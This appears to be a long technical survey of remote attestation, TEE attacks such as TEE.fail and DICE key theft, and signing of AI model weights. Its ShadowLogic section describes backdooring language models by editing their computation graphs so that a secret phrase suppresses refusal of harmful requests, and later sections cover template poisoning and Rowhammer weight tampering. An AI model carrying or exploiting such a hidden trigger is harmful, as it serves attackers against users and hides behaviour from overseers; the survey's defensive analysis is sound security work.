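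That model, the concrete word random access machine, is an abstract machine with fixed-size words, realistic instructions, caches and multiple processors, so it is much closer to a real computer than most theoretical models are. But a real processor may start two instructions in one cycle or hold data in a barely documented buffer. The theorem applies to a device only to the extent that the model describes it, and Doku and Dinda built TrustCheckpoints to find out how well the model describes real devices.

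### TrustCheckpoints

TrustCheckpoints runs on the RockPro64, an inexpensive computer board with an ARM processor. The processor chip has 192 KB of fast memory (SRAM), and the board has 4 GB of slower memory (DRAM). The owner first puts a reference board into a known good state and records a checkpoint, a copy of its memory and processor registers. The owner also runs the checksum 50 to 100 times to establish a baseline running time.

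To check another board of the same model, the owner connects a small microcontroller by a serial cable to act as the clock. The board restores the checkpoint, receives the challenge, and evaluates the polynomial 500 times over all 192 KB of SRAM in a scrambled order. If the answer is correct and on time, the verifier trusts the code in SRAM to hash the copy of the checkpoint in DRAM and clear the rest of DRAM.

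Malware that wants to stay in SRAM has to displace part of the checkpoint, and needs that part back in every pass to compute the right answer. Doku and Dinda write the resulting delay as

P × S / B

where P is the number of passes, S the amount of displaced data and B the speed of the memory it moves to. They tested the smallest case they could think of, in which the adversary displaces one word and swaps it in and out once per pass.

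| Test | Clean run | Standard deviation | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM, one word swapped to DRAM in each pass | 9.590 s | 0.185 ms | about 4 ms |
| SRAM, one word swapped to device input/output memory in each pass | 9.590 s | 0.185 ms | about 1 ms |
| All memory, one 512-byte transfer to and from a storage card | 28.9 min | 16.5 ms | about 3.6 s |

A delay of 1 millisecond slows the check by only 0.01%, much less than the changes in the Pioneer and Checkmate tests. The verifier can still detect it because the delay is more than five times the standard deviation of the clean runs. With 50 runs of each SRAM test, Doku and Dinda report no missed attacks. They also report no false alarms with two of the three statistical rules they tried, and a false alarm rate of 9% with the third.

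Those error rates are uncertain. Even a perfect result on 50 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. One rule flags the most extreme 5% of clean runs, so it should raise some false alarms on the runs used to define it, and the reported rate of zero is hard to explain. In the test of all memory, the delay was about 200 standard deviations, yet one of the two statistical comparisons fell short of the usual threshold for significance, which suggests very few runs. A single 512-byte transfer also shouldn't take 3.6 seconds, so the test may have measured slow attack code more than the unavoidable delay of using storage.

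A more serious problem is that the tests include only adversaries who run the same checksum routine with a swap added. Doku and Dinda argue that nobody can write a faster routine, because each step depends on the previous result and reads from an address determined by it. But in the algorithm they publish, the addresses depend only on the challenge and the position in the sequence. Only the running total depends on the previous result, and an adversary can split that calculation. If a block of m terms contributes A to the total, then

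new total = old total × x^m + A (mod p)

One processor core can compute the old total while another computes A, and a single multiplication and addition then combine the two. The prototype switches off all but one of the board's cores, but it does so in the operating system, which the adversary is assumed to control. An adversary who used two cores could in principle finish in about five seconds instead of ten, which leaves ample time for swapping.

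The scrambled order is also the same in all 500 passes. The honest routine computes each address afresh with a small cipher, while an adversary could compute the whole order once and store it in the unchecked DRAM. Looking up an address there also takes time, so this might not be faster. But the honest routine spends about 0.78 microseconds on each word, which is nearly 400 cycles even at a modest 500 MHz. By Doku and Dinda's own account, the minimum work per word is just one read, one multiplication, one modular reduction and one ⊕ operation.

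Both problems look like faults in this implementation, and they may not affect Gligor and Woo's theorem. Their model includes multiple processors, and a designer could make each address depend on the running total, as SWATT did in 2004. But until someone makes that change and tests it against a determined attacker, TrustCheckpoints is better evidence that a verifier can measure very small delays than that every adversary must cause one.

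The faster mode also weakens the claim of unconditional security. It uses a timed check only for SRAM and compares the checkpoint in DRAM with a stored hash. If this is an ordinary cryptographic hash, an adversary with unlimited computing power could find an altered checkpoint with the same hash. A timed check of all the memory does not rely on a hash, but it takes almost half an hour for 4 GB. At the same speed, a server with 512 GB would need about 62 hours, though its processor would be faster than the small core on this board.

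Even a perfect version would need a carefully controlled machine. Doku and Dinda require a fixed clock speed, since processors normally change speed with load and temperature. The owner has to stop the peripherals that can write to memory on their own, or one of them could change the code just after the check. An interrupt that software can't block spoils the measurement and forces a retry. On PCs and servers with x86 processors, the firmware regularly causes such interrupts, and its code is largely opaque.

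The threat model also excludes changes to the hardware, although the paper's introduction lists hardware implants among the things the method can detect. The verifier must physically possess the device and connect a trusted clock to it. That is feasible for a factory controller on a workbench, but someone renting a server in a distant data centre would have to ask the operator to connect the clock.

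## Attestation signed by hardware

A timed checksum needs a trusted clock and a prover with no outside help, because anyone with the clean program and a fast enough computer can compute the answer. If the prover had a key that its ordinary software couldn't read, another computer couldn't help the adversary, and the verifier wouldn't have to time the response.

Francillon, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation*, worked out how little a device needs for this. They describe attestation as three algorithms:

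- Setup creates a secret key k.
- Attest(k, s) computes a token α from the key and the device's state s, which includes the verifier's challenge.
- Verify(k, s, α) accepts if and only if α equals Attest(k, s).

In this model, a compromised device can obtain valid tokens for many other states. The scheme is secure if the device still has only a negligible chance of producing the right token for the clean state and the current challenge. The adversary works at the software level and can interrupt running code at will.

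### Five properties of the attesting code

The code that computes the token needs exclusive access to the key k. Otherwise, the intruder can read k and compute a valid token over a clean copy of the program.

The device also has to erase every intermediate value that depends on the key. HMAC, a common type of message authentication code, starts by XORing the key with a public constant. If the device leaves the result in memory, the intruder can XOR it with the same constant to recover the key.

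The code must be immutable, because an intruder who could edit it could make it output the key. It must also run directly from read-only memory (ROM), because the intruder could change a copy in ordinary memory.

The attesting code must run without interruption. For example, an intruder on the earlier eight-block device might keep malicious code in block 3 and the original contents of block 3 in block 5, which should be empty. After the attesting code reads blocks 0, 1 and 2, the intruder interrupts it, moves the malicious code into block 1, restores block 3 and clears block 5. The token is correct, but it covers contents that the memory never held all at once. Reading in random order, as SWATT does, doesn't prevent this, because the intruder can interrupt after each address calculation and move the malicious code whenever the next read would hit it. SWATT's verifier would notice the delay,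 but here the verifier doesn't time the answer.

Finally, the attesting code must start only at its first instruction. If that instruction disables interrupts, an intruder who jumps to the second can still interrupt the rest. They might also chain together fragments of the code, which has access to the key k, to copy the key elsewhere.

Francillon and colleagues argue that dropping any one of these properties makes an attack possible. Read-only memory is cheap and common, but low-end processors have no built-in way to reserve a key for one routine or to control where that routine starts, so these two properties need custom circuits.

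### SMART

Two years earlier, El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues (2012), in *SMART*, had built a design with these features. They modified open-source versions of two common microcontrollers, Atmel's AVR and Texas Instruments' MSP430. A check has four steps:

1. The verifier sends a challenge n, the start and end addresses of the memory to check, and optionally an address x where the device should continue afterwards.
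2. A routine in ROM disables interrupts and computes an HMAC, using the key K, over these values and the contents of the chosen memory.
3. The routine stores the result and erases its working memory. If the verifier sent an address x, it jumps there with interrupts still disabled.
4. The device returns the result, and the verifier computes the same HMAC and compares.

A small circuit monitors the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction. The circuit connects K to the rest of the chip only while that address is inside the ROM routine, and any other attempt to read K resets the chip. The chip also resets if the processor enters the routine anywhere but its first instruction or leaves it anywhere but its last. The hardware clears the memory after each reset, so an intruder can't force a reset halfway through the routine and then search for traces of the key.

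The jump to x closes the check-to-use gap for one piece of code. A correct result shows the verifier that the memory held the expected code and that the device ran it immediately after the check, but not what the device runs later.

These changes required fewer than 200 lines of hardware description on each chip and increased the chip's area by about 10%, mostly for the ROM. Checking 1 KB took 287 milliseconds at 8 MHz. At that rate, 16 KB would take over four seconds, during which the device couldn't respond to anything else. That delay would be hard to accept in a medical implant, one of the uses El Defrawy and colleagues have in mind. They acknowledge that SMART may be too slow for some applications.

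SMART is designed to withstand an adversary who gets help from other devices during the check, which timed checksums assume cannot happen. The design assumes that nobody attacks the hardware, for example by measuring the chip's power consumption to work out the key. It also assumes that the device can switch off any peripheral that can write to memory without going through the processor. The security argument is informal, but it covers only about 500 lines of code, few enough for a person to inspect.

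### A signed report from a server

In SMART, the verifier and the device share the key K. A customer who rents a server shares no key with its processor, so the server's hardware signs its report with a private key, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key.

A TPM can sign the measurements taken during start-up, but BIOS Chronomancy showed that firmware that measures itself can send the TPM a false measurement. A trusted execution environment avoids this by having the processor measure the protected program. Newer versions, including Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine. In SEV-SNP, a small separate processor on the chip measures the virtual machine and signs the attestation report.

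Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments*, set out the steps for an SGX enclave:

1. The customer sends the application a random challenge.
2. The enclave prepares its answer and a public key that the customer can use to send it secrets. It passes a hash of this data to the processor.
3. The processor creates a report containing this hash and the measurement it took when it loaded the enclave. It adds a message authentication code that another enclave on the same machine can check.
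4. The quoting enclave, a program supplied by Intel, checks this code and replaces it with a signature.
5. The application sends the signed report, known as a quote, to the customer.

In simplified form, the quote is

Sign_sk(measurement || firmware version || H(challenge || public key))

where sk is the private signing key and H is a hash function.

For TDX, Intel lists several checks that a verifier can make on a quote. Each one blocks a different kind of deception:

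| The customer checks that | Without this check, an adversary could |
|---|---|
| the signature leads back to Intel's certificate | write the whole report in ordinary software and sign it with their own key |
| the firmware is recent enough | use a genuine machine with a known flaw |
| the measurement has the expected value | run altered software in a genuine enclave or virtual machine |
| the report includes the current challenge | replay an old report |
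| the report includes the public key used for the connection | show a genuine machine's report while running the customer's work on another |

The third check is hard because the customer needs to know the right value. They can measure their own program before sending it, but the provider usually supplies the virtual machine's firmware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which uses TEEs for a blockchain, compares the large cloud providers. Google publishes its firmware as a signed binary, without the source code. Microsoft has released the source of the layer that its TDX machines measure, but customers can't rebuild it to confirm that it matches the running version. In both cases, a matching measurement shows only that the server loaded the firmware the provider intended.

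### Malware that keeps the old key

A virtual machine under SEV-SNP can request a signed report at any time, but the measurement in the report covers only the machine's initial memory. If an intruder breaks in later, the measurement stays the same, even in a report that answers a fresh challenge.

A restart should expose any changes to the stored software. Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber (2022), in *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation*, found a way around this on small devices. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a set of standards for attestation on devices too limited for a TPM. Each layer of firmware measures the next as the device starts. A middle layer then derives the attestation key:

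key = F(S, m)

Here F is a key-derivation function, S is a secret that depends on the device and the middle layer, and m is the measurement of the application. Altering the application changes m and therefore the key, so the verifier should reject the device's next answer.

In the attack, the device starts with clean software and derives the valid key. The attacker then uses a memory error in the running application to install two small routines. The first copies the valid key and its certificate to flash memory, which keeps its contents when the device restarts. At every later start, DICE derives a different key because the application has changed, and the second routine replaces that key with the saved one. The device then answers every fresh challenge correctly.

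The two routines take up only 285 bytes. Hristozov and colleagues ran the attack remotely on a Bluetooth microcontroller. They planted the memory error themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often attackers could find one. They cite a survey of embedded operating systems to argue that exploiting such an error is often easy. Of the survey's 20 systems intended for devices of this kind, three could stop the processor from running code in data memory, and none randomised where code is in memory.

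DICE lacks the first of the five properties, exclusive access, because it gives the attestation key to the application. In SMART, the application never gets the key, so malware that takes over the application cannot save it.

Hristozov and colleagues favour two repairs. The device could include a new random value or counter in the key derivation at every start, which would make a saved key useless after a restart. Or the application could attest to the verifier as its first step and delete the key before it offers any network services that an attacker could exploit. Both repairs require a restart for every new attestation, which is awkward for a device that has to run continuously. A firmware update also changes the key, so the verifier can detect an infected device that can't produce the new one. But if the update doesn't fix the memory error, the attacker can break in again and copy the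 new key.

Another problem is that some code is never measured. A virtual machine's host gives it tables that describe the hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the virtual machine's kernel runs with full access to the machine's private memory. An attack called BadAML uses these programs to take control of the virtual machine. According to the Ritual essay, the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on SEV-SNP, and Google publishes no signed reference values for the tables on its cloud. Ivanti's checker had much the same gap because it skipped some directories, but here an adversary can use the gap to run code, not just hide files.

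### WireTap and TEE.fail: reading the key from the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the key used to authenticate its attestation reports. They used an interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and its slot, to record the data passing through it.

The processor encrypts protected data before sending it to memory, so the interposer sees only encrypted data. But current server processors encrypt deterministically:

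C = E_K(address, data)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times, so an attacker can recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this against the Intel enclave that certifies other attestation keys on the machine. Each signature uses a secret one-time number, and the enclave uses parts of this number to select entries from a small table. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry as the enclave fills the table, then recognises the entries as the enclave reads them back. If the table has 16 entries, for example, each lookup reveals four bits, so 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit number. Anyone with the one-time number and the finished signature can calculate the private key, so Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation.

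The attacker also has to control the operating system so they can place the right data on the observed memory channel and pause the enclave at the right moments. That adds little difficulty for an operator, and TEEs are supposed to protect programs even from a malicious operating system.

Earlier estimates put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. The platforms listed in the table come partly from Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), and the times come from the Ritual essay.

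| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Intel processors | 3rd-generation Xeon | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| AMD processors | none reported | Zen 5 |
| Equipment | under $1,000 | under $1,000 |
| Time | under 45 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Forged reports | SGX | SGX and TDX |

Chuang and colleagues could use the extracted key to sign reports with any contents. The Ritual essay mentions one TDX report that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements.

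The result for AMD was more limited. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, but these belonged to ordinary encryption software and did not include the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. This still breaks confidentiality, because an attacker could use the same method to steal a customer's own keys. On Intel hardware, they also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that keeps a shared master key in SGX enclaves. They extracted a node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key. Better protection for Intel's attestation enclaves alone therefore wouldn't prevent such attacks.

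Intel can revoke a leaked key if it finds out about the leak. Chuang and colleagues had set up a bot that produced fake reports with a genuine key, and in November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject them. A verifier with an old list, such as the sample verification tool that came with the bot, would still accept the reports. A criminal with a leaked key would have no reason to publish a bot, so Intel may never learn of the leak.

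### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Even a genuine report with a fresh challenge may come from the wrong machine. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with an Nvidia GPU, which produces its own signed report when it runs in confidential mode. They attacked dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software inside TDX. They had already forged the TDX report, and they presented a GPU report from a different computer as if it came from their own machine. Two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without TEE protection.

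The GPU's signature is real in this attack, so revoking the key that signed the forged report would not affect the GPU's signature. A fresh challenge doesn't help either, because the attacker can pass it to the borrowed GPU and return the answer. The customer has to rely on trusted software on the server to confirm that this GPU is the one doing their work. In the attack, that software ran outside the TEE, under the attacker's control.

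A processor's report also doesn't show where the processor is. Flashbots, a company that builds infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, points out that a valid report looks the same whether the server is in a guarded data centre or a garage. According to the Ritual essay, anyone can download Google's published firmware and start it on their own TDX machine, and the resulting report will look like one from Google's cloud. The operator doesn't need a stolen key, because they can pass attestation honestly and then attach an interposer to read the customer's data.

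### Attacks that Intel and AMD consider out of scope

Intel's announcement says that physical attacks like TEE.fail remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position for SEV-SNP and says that AMD plans no mitigations.

The manufacturers' answer is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud provider to guard its buildings and worries about software-level adversaries, such as an intruder who has taken over the host's operating system. The Ritual essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres. An attacker would need to get an interposer past these, fit it to a live server and retrieve the data, probably with help from several people.

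This doesn't help a customer who suspects the operator. Chuang and colleagues found that many blockchain projects use TEEs so that they don't have to trust operators, and that some let anyone with a valid attestation report join from anywhere. These projects rely on the hardware for protection that its makers say it doesn't provide.

Physical attacks also endanger customers who trust their provider, because an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use that key from any other computer. An intruder in a well-guarded data centre who obtains the key can run the customer's virtual machine unprotected and send a forged report without touching the provider's hardware. A customer who accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor is therefore vulnerable to a software-level adversary as soon as one processor's key leaks anywhere. Customers who trust their provider can treat physical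 attacks as out of scope only if they also check which processor signed the report.

### Ties to a known machine or operator

One direct remedy is a list of approved processors that the customer knows are in secure places. According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain projects were introducing such lists or ways to check that a server is in a particular cloud. A key stolen from a machine outside the approved list or cloud then fails the check, even if nobody has revoked it.

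The Ritual essay calls Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement the most important near-term development. The operator signs a statement that it controls the processor with a particular identifier, and every TDX quote already includes that identifier. A factory reset gives the processor a new identifier, which invalidates old endorsements. The scheme was optional, and its tools weren't yet available when the essay appeared. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also proposes endorsement by organisations to protect against physical attacks, in a form that works across different makes of TEE.

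Some clouds already offer part of this. Microsoft's attestation includes a certificate showing that the machine runs in its Azure cloud. Amazon itself signs the reports for its Nitro enclaves. But unlike Intel's and AMD's TEEs, Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so it doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. Google had no comparable signature for its TDX and SEV-SNP virtual machines, but according to the essay, work on one was under way.

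An endorsement can exclude an anonymous operator with a server in a garage, but the customer still has to trust the operator who signed it. A dishonest operator can endorse a processor and then attach an interposer. The essay reports the view of Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, that removing the host from the trusted parties was never a sound goal. She thinks TEEs are valuable because they make it impractical to compel a provider to hand over customers' data. This claim is much weaker than saying that TEEs protect customers from the operator, but it is more plausible.

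Protection from the operator would need different hardware. The older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because it encrypted identical data differently on every write. Intel gave this up on servers to increase the supported memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that an update to the processor's internal code can't fix the encryption on existing chips. *TEE Anchor* concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic.

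### Software attacks on the attestation system

Some attacks don't require opening the machine. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a flaw in the TDX module, the software that manages protected virtual machines. A malicious virtual machine could make the processor briefly run ahead and read memory outside the permitted range. By timing the effects on the processor's cache, it could potentially read the module's memory one bit at a time.

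Vendors usually respond to a software flaw with an update. The signed report includes the firmware version, so the customer can refuse machines without the fix. This works only if an adversary who has broken the old firmware cannot sign a report with the new version number. On AMD's earlier SEV processors, an adversary could do this because the firmware used the same key to sign reports for every version.

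AMD's answer in SEV-SNP was a key that depends on the version, as Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain. Each chip has a secret root seed, from which it computes a chain of hashes:

s₂₅₅ = root seed, and s_(i−1) = H(s_i)

In simplified form, firmware version v receives a key derived from s_v. Suppose version 7 has a flaw and version 8 fixes it. An adversary who breaks version 7 gets s₇ and can calculate s₆, s₅ and so on, but would have to reverse the hash function to get s₈. They can't sign as version 8, so the customer can safely require that version.

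All of this depends on the root seed. Shen and Qin extracted it from an EPYC Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. They first ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a decryption flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without giving technical details. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold critical secrets but hadn't properly blocked it from writing to them. This gave them two ways to recover the seed. With the seed, an adversary can compute every s_i and forge reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet.

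The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware. An administrator can replace the firmware through the server's management controller without opening the case. SEV-SNP is meant to stop this software-level adversary, so AMD can't dismiss the attack as physical. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD acknowledged the first part and published a security brief on it.

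Shen and Qin claim the result only for Milan, so it is weak evidence about later AMD processors. On Milan, a customer gains little by insisting on the latest firmware, because an adversary with the seed can forge the version number in the report. A cautious customer would refuse all reports from Milan processors unless they had another reason to trust whoever runs the machine.

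## Hashes and signatures of model weights

A hardware-signed report covers the program that the processor measured at the start. If that program runs a language model, its answers depend mostly on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which the program loads later from separate files. An intruder who swaps these files changes the model without changing the program's measurement.

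Some developers therefore sign their models, as software vendors sign updates. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for these signatures, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer introduced it.

### Signing and verifying a model

A model is usually a folder of files. Besides the weights, it contains settings and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model works on. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) goes through the process:

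1. The developer hashes every file in the folder.
2. The signing tool writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and digest.
3. The developer signs the manifest. The tool saves the manifest and the signature in a separate file and leaves the model as it was.
4. The user downloads everything and checks the signature against the developer's public key or identity.
5. The user hashes the files again and loads the model only if every digest matches the manifest.

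For files f₁ to fₙ, the signature is

Sign_sk((path₁, H(f₁)), (path₂, H(f₂)), …, (pathₙ, H(fₙ)))

where sk is the developer's private key and H is a hash function. In Red Hat's example, someone signs a small IBM model and then deletes its settings file, `config.json`. Verification fails even though the weights are intact. Red Hat also explains why there is one signature for the whole list. If every file had its own, people could combine genuine files that were never meant to go together.

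Developers can sign a model's weights with an ordinary key or use Sigstore, a public signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a certificate that is tied to the developer's login and lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, so a company can notice if a rogue insider releases a model in its name.

### Who signs and who checks

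According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM provides signatures for its Granite models, and HiddenLayer reported in 2025 that Google was working on a prototype.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) claim in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that users can verify that a model comes from the expected source and that nobody has tampered with it since. NVIDIA calls its version "end-to-end validation" of the models that customers download. That is generous, because validation ends when the user runs the checking tool, before the model is loaded and run. NVIDIA also tells users to download the model, signature and certificate from the same catalogue service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three, much as SPAWNANT replaced the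 manifest, signature and key on Ivanti's appliances. A user who already had the certificate from another source would notice the replacement.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, by Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), recommends checking the signature every time someone uses the model, but many servers don't. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) reports that KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of servers, accepts whatever files it receives when it fetches a model from ordinary online storage. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed that it verify signatures automatically, but the proposal was still under review when he wrote the paper.

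### The time it takes to hash 140 GB

A model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) at two bytes each takes up

70 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 140 GB

Kliukovkin timed SHA-256, a standard hash function, on files of this size. Downloading them without a check took 2,220 seconds, or 37 minutes. Downloading them and then hashing them took 3,407 seconds. The separate hashing pass therefore added 1,187 seconds, about 20 minutes, at a rate of

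140 GB / 1,187 s ≈ 118 MB per second

This is close to the server's disk limit of about 131 MB per second. Rereading the files took most of the time, so hashing them as they arrived added less than 0.1% to the download time.

If the server repeated the 20-minute pass before every request, it could answer at most 73 requests a day. A faster disk would shorten the pass, and so would hashing the copy already in GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, built a tool that hashes models in GPU memory. On a CPU, hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds. Their fastest GPU method was 11 to 269 times faster, depending on the model and the hash function. If the factor of 269 applies to the 26-second case, and GPT2-XL used four bytes per parameter, the GPU hashed about 66 GB per second. At that rate, a 140 GB model would take about two seconds.

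Two seconds is still a long time to add to every request, especially since the GPU spends that time hashing instead of processing requests. The weights also shouldn't change between requests, so it makes more sense to hash them once at loading, which adds the delay only once per restart.

Operators may be tempted to skip even that check because it slows startup. In Kliukovkin's tests, a server that already had the 140 GB on its disk was ready in 11.7 seconds, and a separate hashing pass would make that start about a hundred times slower. He used a tiny working model padded with random data, so a real one would take longer to load. KServe doesn't repeat its download step when only the model server restarts, so a check built into that step wouldn't run again.

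A check on the stored files also leaves a check-to-use gap, which Sentry narrows by hashing the weights once they are in GPU memory.

### Which adversaries the signature stops

The scheme stops a file-level adversary who replaces the weights on a download site, as signatures on ordinary software do. But the attacker might still get past a badly configured check. They could delete the signature, which works if the server loads unsigned models, so Kliukovkin wants the server not to start if the signature is missing. They could also supply an older version of the model, or a different model from the same developer, with its genuine signature. To prevent this, the user has to specify the model and version they expect, or the exact digest.

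A software-level adversary can skip the check, or run it on the genuine files and then load altered ones. The second method is another copy attack, and it needs little more than 140 GB of extra disk space. The adversary can also use the genuine files to answer a remote customer's challenge. If the customer asks only for the digests of a published model, the adversary can take them from the public manifest without hashing anything. Assisted and hardware-level adversaries can do all of this too.

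Kliukovkin assumes that the server and its system software are trustworthy. Gan and Ghodsi assume the same of whoever runs the check, though they suggest that a trusted execution environment on the GPU could relax this assumption. A signature therefore protects a company that downloads a model and checks it on its own intact machines. It gives much less assurance to the company's customers, who have to trust that the company ran the check and loaded the same files.

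### ShadowLogic: the same weights in a different computation

Even an uncompromised check can miss tampering if it covers only the weights. A model also needs a computation graph, which specifies what operations to perform on the weights and in what order. Some file formats, such as ONNX, store this graph so that different programs can run the same model.

In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) changed the behavior of two language models by editing only their graphs. Earlier research had found that whether a model refuses a harmful request depends largely on one direction in its internal values. Schulz and colleagues located such a direction by comparing the models' values on 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts. They then added operations to the graph that counteract refusal when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. Without the phrase, these operations pass the values on unchanged.

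The attack success rate on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 mini and from 0% to 70% for Llama 3.2 3B. The altered models took 1.2% longer to respond, or about 5 milliseconds on top of 400, so users would be unlikely to notice.

A checksum of the original weights can't detect the ShadowLogic attack, because the attack doesn't change those weights. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the whole graph. An OMS signature already covers the graph if it is in one of the files that the developer signs. ShadowLogic is therefore a good reason not to hash the weights alone, but it doesn't defeat a signature over the complete model. The three researchers work for HiddenLayer, which helped to develop OMS and so has an interest in the recommendation. Their experiment covers only two small models, but the argument for hashing the graph doesn't depend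 on the attack's success rate.

### What a longer manifest can cover

Developers often leave files other than the weights unsigned. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates, which define how a program combines the user's message with other text before passing it to the model. People frequently edit templates after the weights have been signed. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would stop the attack, but according to the paper, this is rare on open model hubs.

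A longer manifest helps to different degrees with the other parts that affect a model's answers:

| Part | What it does | What adding it to the manifest achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Converts text to numbers and back | The check detects any change to the stored file |
| Adapter | Adjusts the model with a small set of extra weights | The check detects a changed adapter, but the server could load a different one afterwards |
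| System prompt | Gives the model the operator's instructions before the user's message | The check detects a change to a stored prompt, but the server could send the model other text |
| Sampling code | Chooses each piece of the answer from the probabilities that the model computes | The check detects a changed program file, but the server could run another program |

The developer can't sign an operator's own adapters and system prompt in advance, so the operator needs a second manifest for them. That manifest describes only stored files, so showing that the server is using them also requires evidence about the serving program, such as a signed measurement of it.

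### Compressed copies that the developer didn't sign

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits, often about four instead of 16. Someone other than the developer usually makes this copy. It is a new file with a different digest, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it.

The person who made a quantized copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who alters the copy can sign it just as validly. To connect the copy to the original, someone has to quantize the original's signed weights again and get exactly the same file. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. Two contained no weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything that their method needed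 to repeat the quantization.

The main gap was the build environment, which includes the compiler and its settings. One setting determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The resulting tiny differences can change the stored weights.

This gap looks fixable. For four repositories that described their inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, details of how each part had been quantized. They could then reproduce seven of eight files exactly. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. A manifest that listed all these inputs would let anyone reproduce the files and compare digests.

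Without exact reproduction, a verifier has to tolerate small differences between honest copies, and an attacker can hide changes within those differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that, in their tests, an attacker could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights unnoticed if the changes were scattered, and more if the verifier allowed for a wider range of environments. In a model with 70 billion parameters, 0.2% is 140 million weights.

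### Weights altered in GPU memory

A manifest of files cannot detect changes to the weights after the server has loaded them. An intruder who controls the server can overwrite them in memory. A technique called Rowhammer can also let an ordinary user of a shared GPU alter them there, without changing any file or program.

Computer memory stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells. If a program accesses the same rows rapidly enough, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip a bit there. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate this on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. It reports eight bit flips across the four sections of memory tested.

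One flip can be enough to ruin a model. A 16-bit weight has one sign bit, five exponent bits e and ten fraction bits m. Its value is normally

±2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311.

The team attacked five image-recognition models. A flip in this position reduced the accuracy of one, ResNet50, from 80.26% to less than 0.1%. Destroying nearly all of a model's accuracy took about eight attempts on average. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect. An operator would soon notice a model that gets everything wrong, so this result is stronger evidence that an attacker can sabotage a model than that an attacker can secretly change its behaviour.

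The attack works only if the attacker and the victim share a GPU, the attacker can steer the victim's weights into a vulnerable spot, and error-correcting code (ECC) is off. ECC stores extra bits so that the memory can repair a single flipped bit. Lin and colleagues found that turning ECC on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. They found no flips on two other GPUs, an A100 and an RTX 3080, but couldn't establish why.

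Later attacks have weakened the case for relying on ECC. *GPUBreach* (2026) uses bit flips to alter the tables that control which memory a program can reach. The attacker can then read and write all of the GPU's memory, which would let them replace weights with values of their choice. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with ECC off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Some flips were close enough together to defeat ECC.

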